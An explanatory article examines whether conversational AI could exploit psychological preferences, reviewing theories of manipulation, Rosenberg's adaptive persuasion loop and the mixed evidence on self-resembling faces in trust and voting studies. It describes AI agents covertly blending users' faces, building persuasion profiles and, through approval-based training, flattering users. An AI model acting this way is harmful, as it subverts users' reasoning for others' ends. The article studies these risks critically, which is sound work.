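# How conversational AI could exploit psychological preferences: resembling faces, hidden tailoring and the evidence

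## What psychological exploitation means, and the argument that AI makes it possible

Conversational AI is software that holds a dialogue with a person by text or speech, such as customer-service bots, tutors, companions and general assistants like ChatGPT. Many of these now have a name, a voice and sometimes a moving face. People favour some faces, voices and manners for reasons unrelated to the merits of what they hear, and a designer who knows these preferences could in principle use them to steer users. The best-known candidate for such use is the facial resemblance effect, the claimed tendency to trust or prefer a face that resembles one's own, even when the viewer has not noticed that their own face was digitally blended into it.

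*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) traces the human features of chatbots back to the earliest ones, starting with ELIZA, a 1964 program. Its creator, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote that he was surprised by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it. In September 2023, Meta launched chatbots with the animated faces of celebrities, including Paris Hilton. Krook argues that the more human a chatbot seems, the more its users trust it and the better it can manipulate them. That worry is plausible, but it combines a view of what manipulation is with several claims about psychology and software, and each needs to be checked separately.

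### The vocabulary of influence

A conversational agent is software that holds a dialogue with a person. An embodied agent also has a face or body, on a screen or in virtual reality. Louis Rosenberg explains in *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation* that, whatever the user sees or hears, such systems generally convert the dialogue to text before a language model processes it. The face can therefore be a separate layer, which a designer can swap without changing what the agent says. An experimenter can do the same to test what effect the face has.

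In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define influence as any change that one party causes in another's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion works openly, through evidence and sound argument. Manipulation is persuasion that covertly exploits weak points in how a person decides, and deception is manipulation through false beliefs. Coercion is not persuasion, because it works by taking options away.

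Researchers define "persuasion" differently. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) limits the word to rational persuasion, so under its definition the same act cannot both persuade and manipulate someone. AI researchers mostly use the word more broadly, to include non-rational influence, partly because, as Jones and Bergen argue, a model instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix good arguments with tricks.

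A nudge deliberately changes the setting in which people choose, steering them without removing any option. For example, a cafeteria manager might put fruit at eye level. Susser and colleagues argue that only some nudges are manipulative. In their view, a nutrition label is not, because it helps people reflect, but putting fruit at eye level plausibly is, because it relies on a bias and works outside people's awareness. They add that the benefit may still justify the placement.

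Psychological exploitation means using a known preference or bias to move a person towards someone else's end, in a way that leaves that person worse off. Manipulation does not always leave the person worse off. For example, a friend who manipulates someone into staying away from an abusive partner is not exploiting them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), draws a related distinction between process harm, which every manipulation does by subverting a person's reasoning, and outcome harm, which occurs only if the person's belief or behaviour changes against their interest. Exploitation in the sense used here involves an outcome harm. It need not be hidden, since a seller can openly play on a buyer's vanity.

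### What makes an influence manipulative

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they also disagree about how to identify harmful cases in practice. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares rival definitions to searchlights, since an engineer who thinks manipulation must be hidden will look for different faults in a product than one who thinks of it as social pressure.

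One old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example, if it worked as popular accounts suggest. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this idea is hard to turn into a definition. Requiring manipulation to bypass deliberation entirely rules out guilt trips and emotional blackmail, whose targets deliberate a good deal, but counting any non-rational influence means that a candidate who dresses up for a job interview is manipulating the panel. Several philosophers have therefore taken a middle position, that a manipulator makes the target respond worse to the reasons there are, without stopping the target from reasoning.

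On the trickery account, influence is manipulative because of the state of mind the manipulator is trying to produce. Robert Noggle's 1996 version is based on norms for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make another person fall short of one of these norms, as Shakespeare's Iago does by giving Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. But a teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody, and most people would still say that nagging can be manipulative.

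The pressure account explains nagging better. It places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, as influence that makes refusing harder but not impossible. A standard example is a doctor who lets a patient see that declining a drug will upset the doctor. The account doesn't explain misdirection, where the target feels no pressure, and most of its defenders claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

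Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly influences another person's decision by targeting and exploiting a vulnerability in how that person decides. The target is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. Nagging and peer pressure are again hard to fit under the definition, because people notice them. Susser and colleagues reply that overt guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert manipulation. That reply seems strained when the person applying the pressure, such as a teenager, never tried to hide it.

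With software, it is harder to say what has to be hidden. Klenk's candidates are the outcome the influencer wants, the psychological mechanism, and the way the message came about. A customer may know that she is talking to a machine designed to sell, and still not know why she finds it likeable. For this reason, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, treat covertness as a matter of degree and doubt that one answer fits every context.

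Klenk himself prefers to define manipulation by indifference. On his view, a manipulator does not care whether the chosen method shows the target any real reason to act. Others have given up on a definition. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, and a given case may have more or fewer of them. It is also unclear which theory leads the field. Klenk's 2024 article calls hidden influence perhaps the most influential idea, but his paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives that place to trickery and then argues that trickery also fails.

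### Four cases

Under the loosest version of the bypassing account, a salesperson's smile and a suit worn to a job interview both count as manipulation, because neither is an argument. Under the other accounts, the smile is not manipulation, because the customer sees it, knows roughly why it is there and can discount it. The smile would become trickery if the salesperson used it to feign a friendship and the customer relied on that friendship.

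A student who picks a tutor avatar that looks like her knows about the resemblance, but she may not know that it makes her more inclined to accept the tutor's answers, if it does. Carroll and colleagues observe that a person can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics. On that reasoning, the avatar is harmless so long as it serves her learning. It would no longer be harmless if the company offered look-alike avatars because it had found that they sell more lessons to students who do not need them, even though the student would see the same screen.

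The blended face is the case that best fits the hidden-influence account. An online shop's agent works a customer's photograph into its own face without her knowledge. The result is a self-morph, an image that blends a person's own face into another face. The shop made the blend for her alone, and she could not easily discover it. It probably also counts as manipulation under the trickery account, since resemblance is no evidence of honesty and trust based on it is unfounded. It does not count as manipulation under the pressure account. Whether the customer suffers outcome harm depends on whether self-morphs change what people do. If they do not, the shop has tried to manipulate her and failed.

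In the last case, nobody intends to exploit the user. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer tunes the first model to score well. Carroll and colleagues point out that such training rewards whatever wins approval, including an authoritative tone on a wrong answer. Flattery could also win approval, and the model would then flatter users although nobody asked for it.

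Susser and colleagues require intention, so on their definition this is not manipulation unless the model itself has intentions. Carroll and colleagues avoid the question of machine minds by saying that a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, but they concede that there is no agreed way to measure this. Klenk's indifference criterion gives a clearer result. Training on approval rewards praise whether or not it is deserved, so the flattery counts as manipulation whatever the developer intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related option, which is to blame a designer who took too little care. This has the advantage of putting responsibility on someone who can act on it. Psychological exploitation requires a *known* preference, so it begins only when a developer discovers the flattery, sees that it keeps customers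 paying to their own loss, and leaves it in place.

### Rosenberg's feedback loop

The argument that conversational AI adds a new danger depends on the agent learning during the conversation, which none of these cases requires. Rosenberg (2023) makes this argument most clearly in *The Manipulation Problem*. He is a virtual and augmented reality engineer who founded Unanimous AI. The idea predates today's language models, since he filed a patent application on "conversational advertising" in 2005.

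He describes a cycle. The agent tries to influence one person, perhaps with a claim or an appeal to emotion. It then senses the person's reaction and adjusts its tactics to have more effect. The cycle repeats within the same conversation until the person gives way or leaves.

Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house and turns the heat up or down to reach a target. In the conversational version, the agent is the controller, the person takes the place of the house, and the target is a third party's goal, such as a sale or a vote. The agent would track the person's reactions at least through their replies, and with a microphone and a camera it could also use tone of voice, facial expression and pupil size. Stored data would let the agent choose an opening style for each person before the conversation starts, and a record of past conversations would show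 which approaches had worked. In a short article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, Rosenberg calls such records "persuasion profiles".

Rosenberg grants that human salespeople already read customers and adjust, but argues that machines will do it better because they can detect expressions too brief or faint for a human to notice, can train on the whole literature of sales technique, and do not forget. He proposes forbidding platforms from adjusting to users' reactions in order to persuade them, for instance by barring platforms from tracking users' emotional reactions in real time.

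Targeted advertising already uses personal data, and Susser and colleagues described online platforms as adaptive well before ChatGPT. Conversational AI differs in the source and amount of its feedback. Rosenberg compares targeted advertising to buckshot and conversational agents to heat-seeking missiles. An advertiser typically selects a message for a type of person, then learns from clicks which message did best on average. A person who ignores the advertisement gives no reason. In a conversation, the same person may say "it's too expensive" or "my sister had a bad experience with one", and the agent can address that objection in its next sentence. The agent can also ask for a reason if the person doesn't give one.

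Rosenberg argues from how such a system would be designed and reports no experiment. The thermostat comparison also makes the agent's task look easier than it is. Heating a room reliably warms it, and a thermometer directly measures the temperature the controller regulates. A conversational agent has to infer a person's beliefs from signs such as a smile or a pause, with perhaps twenty exchanges to learn from and no assurance that any tactic will move that person. The feedback loop could still work, but whether it does needs to be measured.

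An agent can use a resembling face without the loop, because it needs only one photograph before the conversation begins. So an agent could exploit preferences in two ways, by fixing its appearance in advance or by searching for what works as it talks, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### The worry in five premises

Given the disputes over definition, Anne Barnhill, a philosopher who works on manipulation, has suggested that for many practical purposes it is more important to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint, and ask whether it is a problem, than to agree on the word. Stated that way, the worry about conversational AI requires five premises.

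1. A preference reliably shifts people's judgement without bearing on the merits of the matter.
2. An agent can trigger that preference in a particular person.
3. The person does not notice, and so cannot correct for it.
4. The effect changes decisions, beyond what the agent's arguments achieve.
5. The change serves someone else at the person's cost.

All five premises have to hold for the same preference. Evidence for premise 1 from research on faces, combined with evidence for premise 4 from research on well-argued chatbots, does not show that faces change decisions. Premise 4 is especially easy to get wrong, because an agent that persuades people may have done so with facts. The only way to isolate the effect of a face or a manner is to compare two agents that give the same arguments and differ only in that feature. An agent may also use many tricks without their succeeding. In experiments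 with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far it changed minds.

Premise 3 is really two claims, and they can come apart. A person might notice a flattering tone and warm to it anyway. Premise 5 is the one that experiments can least settle, because researchers may not inflict real losses on their participants. Akbulut and colleagues set up only small, ostensible harms for that reason. Much of the case for premise 5 therefore has to come from the incentives of whoever runs the agent. (The law sets its own threshold for harm, which an influence may fail to reach even if all five premises are true of it.)

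### How to read the experiments

Three statistical ideas are enough to follow the evidence on premises 1 and 4, which concern how large an effect is as well as whether it exists. Suppose an experimenter recruits 100 people. Fifty talk with an agent whose face is a self-morph, and the other fifty talk with one whose face is a control morph, the same kind of blend made with a stranger's face. Both agents use the same words, and afterwards everyone rates their agent's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. The average rating is 56 in the self-morph group and 52 in the control group. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average, is 20 points in each group.

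The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, here (56 − 52) / 20 = 0.2. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the self-morph gives the higher rating about 56 times in 100, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve, compared with 50 times if the face made no difference.

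Another hundred people would have produced a somewhat different gap. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 4 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, from about −4 to 12 points, or roughly −0.2 to 0.6 in units of d. Because this range includes both zero and a medium-sized effect, the experimenter cannot claim either that faces have an effect or that they do not matter.

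Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size, which it does if its confidence interval excludes zero. With fifty people in each group and a true d of 0.2, the power is about 17%. To reach the customary 80%, the experimenter would need about 390 people in each group.

Low power also inflates the effects that studies detect. In this example, the interval excludes zero only if the observed gap is at least about 8 points, twice the true gap of 4, so any positive effect detected is overstated at least about twofold. A small study of a large effect need not exaggerate, because it can detect the effect at its true size. But when the true effect is small and journals mostly publish positive results, averaging the published figures from small studies will overstate the effect.

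## Why a face that resembles one's own might be trusted more

If people trust a stranger more because the stranger looks like them, premise 1 is true of faces, since resemblance is not evidence of honesty. Since around 2000, psychologists have used digitally altered photographs to test whether people do this. They usually call the effect facial resemblance, self-resemblance or facial similarity, not "face-morphing affinity effect". They disagree about why it occurs, and each explanation implies something different about which faces people would trust and for what.

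### How a self-morph is made

To blend two photographs, a researcher marks matching points, called landmarks, on both faces, such as the pupils and the corners of the lips. Software averages the two positions of each landmark, stretches both photographs to fit the averaged positions, and then averages the colours pixel by pixel. The researcher can weight the averages to make the blend resemble one face more than the other.

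Take a blend of 60% stranger and 40% participant. Suppose the outer corner of the left eye is 120 pixels from the left edge and 200 pixels from the top in the stranger's photograph, and 130 and 190 pixels in the participant's. In the blend, its position is:

- from the left: 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 130 = 124 pixels
- from the top: 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 190 = 196 pixels

The corner has moved four-tenths of the way from the stranger's position to the participant's. The same calculation applies to every other landmark and to colour. A spot with a brightness of 150 in the stranger's photograph and 200 in the participant's gets 170 in the blend.

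Direct blending works badly for faces of different sexes, because a woman's face averaged with a man's comes out androgynous. A second method avoids this by measuring how a participant's face differs from the average face of their own sex, then applying half of that difference to the average face of the other sex. If a woman's eyes are 6 pixels further apart than the average woman's, the software moves the average man's eyes 3 pixels further apart. The resulting face has some of her proportions, but it looks more feminine than the average man's only if her face is more feminine than the average woman's.

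Blending faces removes unusual features, and people find average faces attractive. Participants might prefer a morph containing their own face to an ordinary photograph simply because it is a morph, so a fair test must compare it with other morphs. Giang, Bell and Buchner (2012), in *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?*, therefore paired each participant with another of the same sex and used that person's face to make the control morphs.

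In another design, participants form small groups, and each group judges one set of faces that includes a morph of every member. Each member's self-morph serves as a control morph for the others. Suppose Anna prefers her own morph in five out of six comparisons, and the others in her group prefer it in three out of six on average. Her score is 5 − 3 = 2. If she preferred her morph simply because it was good-looking, the others would prefer it as often as she did, and her score would be zero.

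But Anna's self-morph is still more familiar to her than the control morph, as well as more like her. She has seen her own features in mirrors and photographs all her life, and she has never seen the stranger's.

### The trust game

In *Facial resemblance enhances trust*, the psychologist Lisa DeBruine (2002) tested whether resemblance affects decisions about money. In her two-person game, the first player either splits a small sum equally with a partner or lets the partner divide a larger sum, fairly or selfishly. Choosing the second option is a measure of trust, because the first player gains only if the partner is fair. Participants saw a photograph of each supposed partner, which DeBruine had altered to resemble either the participant or a stranger.

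According to *Facing the truth*, McMaster University's news release about the study, when partners resembled the participants, the participants trusted them more than two-thirds of the time. They trusted other partners only half the time. Another 24 students, who saw the same pictures but whose own faces were not in any of them, showed no such difference, so the pictures themselves were not unusually trustworthy.

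Resemblance did not make participants more trustworthy. When a partner had trusted them with the money, they were as likely to take the selfish option whether or not the partner resembled them. A shop that wanted to exploit its customers would still benefit from the added trust, because it needs customers to rely on its agent, not to be generous towards it.

The gap of at least 17 percentage points is large for such a slight change to a photograph. According to Giang and colleagues, it came from only 24 participants, so it may well be an overestimate. Krupp, DeBruine and Barclay reported in 2008 that resemblance also increased cooperation in a group game. This makes the first result less likely to be a fluke, although the two studies share a researcher.

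### Three explanations

**Kin recognition.** In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed how natural selection could favour helping relatives, who carry many of the same genes. It does so when r > c/b, where r is the degree of relatedness, c is the helper's loss in reproductive success and b is the relative's gain. For full siblings r is one half, so selection favours helping if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. An animal that could tell its relatives from strangers would direct its help better. One way to do so is phenotype matching, in which the animal compares another's appearance or smell with a stored template of its family. Ground squirrels raised apart from their siblings, for instance, are less aggressive towards them than towards unrelated squirrels.

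The kin-recognition explanation is that people respond to a face morphed to resemble their own a little as they would to a cousin's. DeBruine, Jones and colleagues point out in *Social perception of facial resemblance in humans* that people should favour relatives when they give help but, because inbreeding is harmful, be wary of them as mates. Kin recognition therefore predicts that resemblance will raise trust but not sexual appeal, and may even make a face less sexually appealing.

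**Familiarity.** People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and the same may be true of faces. According to one well-supported theory, the brain stores each face by how it differs from an average of all the faces a person has seen. Often seeing one's own face would shift that average towards it, making similar faces seem more typical and more pleasant. This explanation doesn't require a mechanism for recognising relatives. If familiarity explains the effect, resemblance to one's own face should improve most judgements of a face, including its sexual appeal, and resemblance to other familiar faces should do the same.

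People may favour others who resemble them because they think well of themselves. Farmer, McKay and Tsakiris (2013), in *Trust in Me*, cite research showing that people tend to rate themselves as more trustworthy than average. Someone who sees herself this way might assume that a stranger who looks like her is trustworthy too. If so, the effect should be strongest in people who consider themselves very honest, and other similarities, such as a shared opinion or hobby, should also increase trust.

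Farmer and colleagues also found the reverse effect. Participants saw a partner's face as more similar to their own after that partner had behaved well in a trust game. A survey that asked people how much they trusted their friends and how much those friends looked like them could therefore show a link even if resemblance had no effect on trust. To test whether resemblance affects trust, an experimenter has to alter the face, or at least measure the likeness without asking the participant.

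In a variant of the familiarity account, Giang and colleagues suggest that we learn our relatives' faces while growing up, and that some of our feelings about these relatives carry over to strangers who look like them. Psychologists call this transference. This variant also predicts that people who were badly treated at home should trust such strangers less.

### Which results separate them

Resemblance and familiarity are hard to separate because a person sees her own face every day, and her relatives are usually both familiar and similar to her. Asking whether a face seems familiar might reveal the manipulation, so researchers have instead looked for situations in which the explanations predict different results.

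In a second experiment, DeBruine made the partners in the trust game resemble celebrities such as Ben Affleck and Sarah Michelle Gellar. Participants did not trust these partners more. This is only moderate evidence against familiarity as the explanation for the trust, because a film star's face is much less familiar than one's own.

In 2004 DeBruine tested whether the effect of resemblance depends on the sex of the face. She asked 53 men and 55 women to choose the more attractive face from every possible pair in a set of seven, once with male faces and once with female ones. Each set included a face altered to resemble the participant. With faces of their own sex, both men and women chose the resembling face more often than other members of their group did. With faces of the opposite sex, the men showed no clear preference, and the women's slight preference was not statistically significant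 after DeBruine corrected for running four tests.

Kin recognition can explain this pattern. Calling someone of one's own sex attractive mostly expresses general approval, at least for heterosexual participants, while calling someone of the opposite sex attractive may also express desire. But familiarity could explain it too, if the brain keeps separate averages for male and female faces and one's own face affects only one of them. DeBruine tested this by asking 78 other students to choose the more typical face in each pair instead of the more attractive one. They picked faces resembling themselves more often than others did, and the effect was about as strong for opposite-sex faces as for same-sex ones. So the altered faces of both sexes apparently seemed more familiar, but only the same-sex faces clearly became more attractive. However, a test with 78 people could easily miss a modest difference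 in familiarity between same-sex and opposite-sex faces.

DeBruine's 2005 experiment measured trust and attraction separately. The 66 men and 78 women judged only opposite-sex faces, shown in pairs. For each pair, they chose which person was more trustworthy, which was more attractive for a long-term relationship, and which was more attractive for a short-term one. Each set contained nine faces, which made 36 pairs per question.

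| Question | Effect of resemblance | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy | Chosen more often | 0.004 |
| More attractive, long-term | No difference | 0.49 |
| More attractive, short-term | Chosen less often | 0.037 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers customarily treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. The fall in short-term appeal meets that threshold in a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value, but a two-tailed test would give about 0.07. The evidence for a difference between trust and attractiveness is stronger, with a two-tailed p-value of 0.003. Participants also tended to find the same faces both trustworthy and attractive, as people usually do, but this link was much weaker for the faces that resembled them.

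In the 2005 result, resemblance raised trust but not sexual appeal. This is the best evidence that familiarity is not the whole explanation, because familiarity should have raised both. An experiment in *Visual adaptation to masculine and feminine faces influences generalized preferences and perceptions* supports that reasoning. After looking at a series of masculine or feminine faces, people preferred new faces of the kind they had just seen, and the exposure also changed how trustworthy they found masculine faces.

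Twins offer another way to separate the explanations. Bressan and Zucchi (2009), in *Human kin recognition is self- rather than family-referential*, tested 70 Italian twins who had grown up together, in 17 identical and 18 fraternal pairs. Each twin saw two faces of their own sex. One combined 35% of the twin's face with 65% of a model's, and the other combined the co-twin's face with the model's in the same proportion. The researchers asked each twin which person they would help in case of danger and which they would encourage a brother or sister to marry.

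The twins chose their own morph 63% of the time for help and 64% for the marriage, against 50% by chance. Identical twins did not differ reliably from fraternal ones. Bressan and Zucchi argue that twins who grow up together see each other's faces more than their own, so if people judged strangers against familiar faces, the twins should have preferred the co-twin's morph. They conclude that people compare strangers with an image of themselves. This would be an evolutionary advantage, because a child unsure who its father was could still recognise relatives on his side.

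That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With 70 people, the 95% confidence interval around 63% runs from about 52% to 74%, and the 34 identical twins are too few to tell us much on their own. Most of the twins were also adults, with an average age of about 30, and many had presumably seen their own reflection more often than their twin in recent years. Bressan and Zucchi reply that the preference should then have grown with age, and it did not. But each twin made only two choices, so a gradual change would have been hard to see. The experiment also had no control morph made from a stranger, so it can't show how much participants preferred either their own morph or their co-twin's to that of an unrelated face.

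The twin study gives some evidence against transference. If feelings about the co-twin affected the choice, twins on bad terms should have avoided the co-twin's morph more than twins on good terms did. Bressan and Zucchi asked each participant to rate the relationship from 1 to 10, and the ratings were unrelated to the choices.

None of these experiments is a good test of attraction to similar people as an explanation. A woman who thinks herself honest might trust a man who looks like her without finding him attractive, as DeBruine found in 2005. She might also prefer a morph made from her own face to one made from her sister's, and not respond to one made from a celebrity's. Researchers could separate this explanation from kin recognition by measuring people's opinion of their own honesty before showing them any faces. Comparing adopted people with others would help show whether the template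 comes from relatives' faces or from people's own reflection, since adoptees grow up among faces that do not resemble their own.

On balance, the results support kin recognition better than familiarity alone, although one result fits kin recognition poorly. Hamilton's rule is about helping relatives, so a person who takes a partner for a relative should be less willing to cheat that partner. In the 2002 trust game, resemblance did not make players less willing to cheat.

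### Whether the effect survives more realistic conditions

Most of DeBruine's positive results come from forced choices between nearly identical faces. The experimenter makes several versions of one average face that differ only in whom they resemble, and participants must pick one. Giang and colleagues object that this procedure can detect even a minimal effect. Participants have nothing else to go on, so a very slight preference can decide the choice. In ordinary life, people can also judge by expression, voice and reputation, and they seldom choose between near-copies.

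Giang and colleagues therefore showed faces one at a time, and blended each participant's face with photographs of real people instead of an average face. Fifty-eight students played a game for small sums with 40 supposed partners, half of whom resembled the student. In each round the student invested 15 or 30 cents. A cooperative partner matched the investment, while a cheat invested nothing. The game then added a third to the pot and split it equally. A student who invested 30 cents gained 10 cents with a cooperator and lost 10 cents with a cheat, so investing more was a sign of trust.

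Students invested no more with partners who resembled them, even in the first rounds, before they had been cheated. They did not rate those partners as more likeable, and when they could not remember how a partner had behaved, they were no more likely to guess that the partner had cooperated.

The researchers had also made sure that the resemblance was strong enough. Other students who saw the photographs judged the participants and their morphs to be more closely related than actual parents and children. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, likeable faces had attracted clearly larger investments, so a face can affect how much people invest. Resemblance did affect memory, since participants were later more accurate at recognising faces that resembled their own.

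This failure to find the effect is serious evidence against it, and the study's conditions were closer than DeBruine's to those of using a conversational agent, because users also normally meet agents one at a time. But the study could have missed a small effect. The researchers calculated that it had a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect on investments. They conclude that the effect is probably too small, compared with those of other facial cues, for natural selection to have produced a special mechanism for it. They also doubt that such a mechanism would have been much use, because people generally know who their relatives are from growing up with them.

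Other results are also mixed. In 2016 Lindová and colleagues found that resemblance did not make opposite-sex faces seem more trustworthy, which conflicts with DeBruine's 2005 finding. DeBruine obtained a weak result when she asked 53 students to choose between infant faces, each a morph of a real baby and one of five students. Students choosing at random would pick their own morph 20% of the time. They picked it 34% of the time as the most attractive baby, but only 25% of the time as the one they would adopt and 21% as the one they would be comfortable spending the most time with. When DeBruine combined all five questions, students chose their own morph more often than other students chose it, but only the result for attractiveness was clear by itself.

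In the largest recent study, Amy Zhao and colleagues at the University of Queensland analysed 2,285 three-minute speed dates between 682 heterosexual students, rather than asking people to rate pictures in a laboratory. They used facial landmarks in unaltered photographs of the students to calculate how similar each pair's faces were. After each date, the students rated their partner's facial attractiveness and how kind and understanding the partner was.

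Students rated partners whose faces resembled their own as kinder and more understanding. They also rated them as more attractive, but this link was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for how average each face was. Averageness did not explain the kindness ratings. An average face tends to resemble any given rater, because it is close to most other faces, and it also tends to be attractive. Researchers who use unaltered faces and ignore this can mistake the appeal of average faces for a preference for faces like one's own.

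The kindness result suggests that resemblance may still matter when people can hear each other and see each other move, contrary to what Giang and colleagues expected. But Zhao and colleagues measured resemblance instead of assigning it, and people who look alike may get on better because they are also more likely to share a background. Being kind and understanding is also not quite the same as being trustworthy, and nobody on these dates had to risk any money.

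The same-sex and opposite-sex results also limit what a designer could expect from a resembling face. DeBruine's trust game used partners of the participant's own sex, and the evidence on trust in opposite-sex faces is mixed. An agent that relied on being attractive might gain nothing from resembling a user of the opposite sex, and could even do worse if resemblance does reduce short-term appeal.

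## Tests of morphed faces on votes, purchases and disclosure

A shop that blended a customer's features into its agent's face would need her to buy something or reveal something useful about herself, not just rate the agent more highly on a questionnaire. Two research teams have tested whether self-morphs can change decisions like these. At Stanford, researchers blended voters' faces into photographs of politicians and reported that voters moved towards the candidate who looked like them. Ten years later, researchers at Bar-Ilan University and Carnegie Mellon University used self-morphs to advertise services and found no effect.

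People who warn about AI still tend to treat the effect as established. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes hypothetical "Intellimorphic Avatars" that would capture a user's features in real time and add hints of them to the avatars' faces. It cites research as showing that adding a small fraction of a person's own features to a face can significantly increase that person's trust. The passage does not mention the failed experiments.

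### Voters and candidates

The Stanford communication researchers Jeremy Bailenson and Shanto Iyengar published the pilot study *Transformed Facial Similarity as a Political Cue* with Philip Garland and Nick Yee in 2006. They blended participants' faces into a photograph of a male politician, and men and women reacted differently. Some of that difference may come from the feminising effect of direct blending, which *No increased inbreeding avoidance during the ovulatory phase of the menstrual cycle* also warns about. A woman may have been reacting as much to the politician's softer features as to his resemblance to her.

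*Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence* (Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2008) reported three further experiments. In Experiment 1, 73 people evaluated Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, the candidates for governor of Florida in 2006. The researchers chose these candidates because they were unfamiliar. Each participant saw one candidate's face blended with their own and the other candidate's face blended with another voter's. Each blend was 60% candidate and 40% voter.

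The researchers subtracted each person's preference for Crist from their preference for Davis, so that a negative score favoured Crist. Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them?*, a political scientist's commentary on the paper, gives the averages. People whose own faces were in Crist's photograph scored −0.60, and people whose faces were in Davis's scored 0.37. The statistical test gave F(1,60) = 7.10 and p = 0.01. F compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them, and with two groups it converts to an effect size:

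d = 2 × √(F / 60) = 2 × √(7.10 / 60) ≈ 0.69

Bailenson and colleagues called this an extremely large effect. Good Authority calls it "moderate", because the groups differ by about one point on a scale that runs in practice from −4 to +4. By the usual labels for d, it is between medium and large. But because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.2, so the data are compatible with either a small or a very large effect. An experiment of this size reaches statistical significance only if the observed d is at least about 0.47. If the true d were 0.2, the experiment would have had roughly a 13% chance of detecting it, and whenever it did, the estimate would have been more than twice the true value.

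Experiment 2 used two well-known candidates, George W. Bush and John Kerry. One week before the 2004 presidential election, members of a national sample answered a survey about the two men while looking at their photographs side by side. Some participants saw their own face blended into Bush's and a stranger's into Kerry's, and others saw the reverse. The 178 people in the published analysis leaned towards voting for the candidate who resembled them, and the result was statistically significant on a one-tailed test. Using a one-tailed test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, but it is more lenient than a two-tailed test.

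Bailenson and colleagues also concluded that resemblance influenced independents and weak partisans but not strong partisans. That conclusion requires evidence that the effect differed between the two groups, but the test for that difference (the interaction) had a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive at best. Still, it makes sense that people with a firm loyalty would pay less attention to a face.

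Experiment 3 had 270 participants and eight politicians who might have run for president in 2008. They included a man and a woman from each party at each level of familiarity. For example, the familiar Democrats were Hillary Clinton and John Edwards, and the less familiar ones were Jennifer Granholm and Evan Bayh. Resemblance improved evaluations of the less familiar politicians only. Sharing a party or policy views with a politician had a larger effect than sharing facial features.

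The researchers then pooled their experiments and reported the share of variation in people's evaluations that the blending accounted for, after removing variation due to other measured factors. This share, called partial eta-squared, was 0.04 for unfamiliar candidates and 0.00 for familiar ones.

The pooled effect of zero for familiar candidates includes Bush and Kerry. An effect limited to weak partisans could shrink to almost nothing when averaged over all voters, so the pooled result does not strictly contradict Experiment 2. But it makes the best-known case, a presidential election, the weakest evidence in the paper. Customers are unfamiliar with a shop's AI agent when they first use it, so the result for unfamiliar candidates is the relevant one. If the pattern holds, an assistant's face should matter less to someone who has used it for a year and has other grounds for judging it.

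### Whether anyone noticed

Bailenson and colleagues found that about 3% of participants suspected the photographs had been retouched, but none suspected that their own photograph had been used. If the researchers questioned all 521 people who finished the three experiments, the true detection rate for such blends is probably below 0.6%, since a higher rate would very likely have produced at least one detection.

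This is good evidence for the first half of premise 3, that the person does not notice, but it applies to still photographs of someone else, seen by people with no reason to expect a trick. It also does not show that the blends influenced people, since a change too slight to notice may be too slight to have an effect.

In October 2008 Stanford's news service reported that people in follow-up tests reacted negatively when they learned that someone was blending their picture with a candidate's. A campaign or company that used such morphs would therefore risk losing more trust than it had gained if the practice became public.

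### What the newspapers heard

The strongest claims came from the presidential experiment, and they predate the published paper. In a 2005 conference paper, *Facial Identity Capture and Presidential Candidate Preference*, Bailenson, Iyengar and Yee wrote that "we manipulated the outcome of the 2004 Presidential election", meaning the outcome within their own sample. They described three groups, one of which saw unaltered photographs of both candidates.

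According to Stanford's article, these groups totalled 240 people, and those who saw the unaltered photographs favoured Bush by 46% to 44%. People whose faces were blended into Bush's photograph favoured him by 13 points, and those whose faces were blended into Kerry's favoured Kerry by 7. Bailenson told the news service that resemblance, rather than the issues or the candidates' characters, had decided the election in the sample.

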